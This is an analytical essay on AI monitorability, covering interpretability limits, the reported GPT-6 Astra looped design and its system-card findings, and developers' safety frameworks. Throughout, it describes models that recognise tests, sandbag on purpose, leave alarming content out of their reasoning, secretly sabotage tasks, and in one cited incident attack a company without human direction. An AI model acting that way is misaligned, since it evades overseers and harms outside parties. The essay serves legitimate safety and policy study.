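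The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed the early part of this argument. It allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below certain thresholds. A developer doesn't need to know why a model refuses to help make a biological weapon if the model couldn't give useful help however people phrased the request. If the next model could help, the developer would need to know whether it would keep refusing in situations that nobody had tested.

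Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model will behave well in deployment if the model can recognise a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only during tests. If the model recognises every test, it would pass them all whether or not it behaves well elsewhere, so a perfect score should leave the developer's estimate at 10%, however many tests there are. Evidence about the model's reasoning could change that estimate, because a model that behaves well only during tests would have different reasons for its answers than a model that always behaves well.

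Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The answer may reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He expected that AI systems might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. He thought these systems would be so autonomous, and so important to the economy and national security, that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

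Amodei's proposed remedy is a kind of brain scan that would find a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. In an early trial of the idea, one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Anthropic had identified only about 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small one might contain a billion.

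Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei himself guessed that a dependable scan would take five to ten years. On those estimates, the models that most need a scan could arrive years before one is available.

### Whether interpretability methods can give that assurance

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that looking inside models was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) abandons that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, accepting that behaviour is unreliable evidence but arguing that interpretability has equally serious problems. The tools make errors, and models store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, which makes the concepts hard to separate. Proving that something is absent is also very hard. If a model had a billion concepts, a scan covering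 99% of them would leave ten million unexamined.

Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods. The benefit depends on whether the methods fail in different cases. If two monitors each miss 20% of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of those faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second monitor adds nothing. Interpretability may be useful in the combination even if it is no more accurate than the other methods, because it uses a different kind of evidence.

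By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for narrower work that researchers can check on today's models. One influence was Anthropic's research on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which a simple method of altering the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones. Such work matters to the capability argument because a test is more informative if researchers can stop the model from recognising it.

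Amodei and Nanda disagree more about whether anyone can supply the evidence than about whether it is needed. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people. If he is right, the need to understand AI systems could keep growing with their capability while the methods for understanding them fall further behind. Developers would then have to hold back, hope that AI researchers find better methods, or accept the risk.

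Nanda considers a model's written reasoning a more promising source of evidence in the near term. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to keep that reasoning monitorable. They wanted companies to publish the results of monitorability tests and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They accepted that a large improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

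They also warned about new designs that let a model reason without writing out its steps. One example, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before the model produces a word.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, that would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, and reportedly resembled the method of Geiping and colleagues.

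The move drew fierce criticism. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

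Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI normalized the technique, competitors might take it much further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces his reply in full. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He admitted that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and becoming less dependable, but said this was for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

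The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the original report "very bad if true". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Larsen welcomed the news that depth had risen only slightly, but still thought it very important that companies go no further without much better safety tools.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

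OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more often stayed within the limits people had set. The system card also reports that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than Sol's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
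| Simulated tasks in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at following instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it solved half the time without written reasoning, in minutes of human work | 3.6 | 30.9 |

UK AISI measured the last of these and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. The instructions in the third row included avoiding certain words. A model that can control its reasoning this well could also leave out anything that would alarm a monitor, so OpenAI wants this figure to be low.

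Monitorability fell mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra reasoned at greater length, the difference from Sol mostly disappeared, except on some health questions. There, information that testers had added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This is like copying a dose from an old note and then writing out a textbook calculation. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, so a person reading the answer could be better informed than a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

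A less monitorable model might get fewer flags because monitors miss more, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If OpenAI's monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models would be equally bad only if it caught about 42% of Astra's. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a coding project, its monitors caught a much larger share than that. One designed for the test, which saw both the model's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly every attempt. Deleting data or switching off a safeguard leaves a trace regardless of what the model writes beforehand.

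Faults that leave no such trace are a bigger problem. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities and to hide that it was doing so, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this on its own. This weakens even the early part of the capability argument, because a model must have been trying for its low score to show that it is too weak to do harm.

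Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested Astra and found few cases of deception or sabotage. But at one reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because of this and its limited testing time, Apollo considered the low rate of misbehaviour no substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by excluding every simulated coding task in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a possible test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the remaining tasks. However, this comparison relies on the models writing down their suspicions, and Astra writes down less.

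### Whether limited depth is reassuring

Critics arguably made too much of the looped design. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger adds hidden computation in the same way. Nobody had treated each increase in model size as crossing a red line.

A looped model may be easier to deepen than an ordinary model, because deepening an ordinary model means training a new one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared the number of loops to a dial that OpenAI could have set low for now and could later turn up with little or no retraining. Pachocki's statement about current depth doesn't rule this out.

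*How concerned should we be* suggests that the number of loops may not rise very far. According to its AI-written summary of the research literature, one looped model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops, but a later model with 20 billion parameters used only two. That would make a race towards hundreds of loops less likely. It is weak evidence about Astra, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how closely Astra's design resembled these much smaller models.

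Even a modest increase in depth may matter. The same essay cites an estimate that adding 30% more layers doubles the length of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning. Doubling the number of layers would then make those problems about six times as long. The researchers were not very confident in the figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Even so, "within a factor of two" could be true and still allow a large change. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving raised a related objection before Astra's release. Experts in computational complexity had told Irving that a limit on depth has to be very low to be of much use.

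A test by an outside user supports the same conclusion. *Recurrent KV Cache Sharing May Undermine the Bounded Depth* reports that without written reasoning, Astra could solve problems about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, since models of similar depth can differ in how much they work out without writing it down.

OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This control had grown during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good results, unlike in earlier models. It also correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing. Mowshowitz doubts that rising intelligence is the whole explanation, since general progress would have suggested five to nine minutes on UK AISI's test, not 30.9.

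Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one. A company can undo a design change, but if monitorability falls because models are getting more intelligent, every company faces the same decline. Risk and opacity vary independently between a dosing formula and a film recommender, but here they would rise together, because the improvements that let a model do more harm would also let it do more without writing anything down.

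### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's view more fully in *An Alien Mind*, three days after the release. Because developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, Pachocki thinks being able to check whether alignment methods have worked is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly checked by reading a model's written reasoning. It avoids any training that rewards or punishes the content of that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

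The essay gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better early training lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

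Pachocki hopes that researchers can slow the decline or combine written reasoning with evidence from inside the network. But he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He also says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

This goes further than many of the critics had asked, which is notable from someone whose company had just released the model. An obvious objection is that if monitoring is so important and already declining, OpenAI could have waited to release the model until it understood why. OpenAI answered in the system card that alignment is the main protection and monitoring an additional one, and that Astra respected safety limits more often than Sol. Whether that is enough depends on how much one trusts the alignment tests, some of which relied on reading Astra's reasoning.

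### Proposals to limit or disclose hidden reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that must write out long chains of reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. It also advises against training written reasoning to "look nice", and avoids recommending that companies publish it, because public scrutiny could pressure them to clean it up.

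Astra is arguably consistent with this preference, since it still needs written reasoning for hard problems. The brief sets no numerical limit on hidden reasoning and says other considerations may override its advice. The condition for relaxing the preference, "similar insight", is also vague. If Nanda is right about the limits of interpretability, the industry could wait a long time for such insight, or disagree about whether it had been achieved.

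A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, which would be easier to check. It defined near-frontier models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. The reports would also cover internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has invested much in it.

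Outsiders would verify the figures without having to see the designs. Redwood suggests that interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements to the verifier could be enough. That would protect trade secrets, though it relies on employees being willing to speak up.

Redwood doesn't consider depth sufficient on its own, and suggests that companies could also compare how much a new method improves a model's abilities with and without written reasoning. A change that raised overall ability by 10% but ability without written reasoning by 60% would deserve attention even if depth stayed the same. Astra would probably have stood out by this measure. Redwood also suggests that companies let outside experts run their own monitorability tests, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

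The proposal sets no limit, so a company could comply fully while building a model that nobody can monitor. But disclosure would have prevented much of the confusion in September, when outsiders had to judge Astra from a news report and a short post by the company's chief scientist. It could also help legislators. In 2025, Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models because it was unclear what such a law should specify. A law could specifically require companies to disclose a figure for depth, although this is a crude measure.

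### The cost of staying monitorable

A company that keeps a monitorable design may have to accept worse performance or higher computing costs. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this the "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each may abandon monitorability for fear that competitors will do so first.

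They consider voluntary agreements between companies, national laws and international agreements, and argue that the right choice depends on how the cost to developers compares with the benefit to society. If the cost is low, companies might keep a voluntary promise. If it is high, a company that kept its promise could lose customers to one that didn't, and companies bound by a national law could lose customers to foreign competitors in the same way.

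Estimates of how much efficiency a company would lose by sticking to the standard design vary widely. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At that rate, the company would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. But a reader's comment on *How concerned should we be* gives one recent looped model a speed advantage of only about 30%. A voluntary agreement might hold if companies gave up that much speed, but probably not if they needed ten times as much computing power.

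Developers themselves also benefit from monitorability. They use written reasoning to find faults in their models, and customers may avoid an agent that nobody can check. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expected monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. These benefits partly offset the drawbacks of staying monitorable, but they don't account for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

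Whatever the cost turns out to be, Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies publish monitorability results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance before any agreement exists, and that researchers work on monitoring the next generation of designs in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

The largest developers have published frameworks that link safeguards to what a model can do. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The framework therefore required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted copies of it, monitored its reasoning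 and actions whenever it used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider use by staff.

OpenAI's duties increased with the model's capability, but they only covered protecting and monitoring it. Astra reached the company's highest cybersecurity level and became less monitorable at the same time, and OpenAI still released it. A rule based on the capability argument would have required clearer evidence about the model's reasoning at that point, or an equally good substitute.

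Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made a more direct connection in its 2025 version. The company proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning if the model became good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight. If a model could undermine human control despite this monitoring, further measures might be necessary, and the company was still researching what they should be.

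Anthropic has moved away from fixed steps in its scaling policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The 2025 version also called for a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals before it relied on a model able to do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised around a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

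Flexible reporting can still bring problems to light. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's Risk Reports disclosed that the company had accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning less honest. Anthropic's record of changes says that since April, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request an external review of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers. But under this approach, the company and its reviewers largely use their own judgement to decide how much evidence a more capable model needs.

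OpenAI has come closest to promising a minimum level of monitoring. The Astra system card says the company will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't specify the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close Astra came to it.
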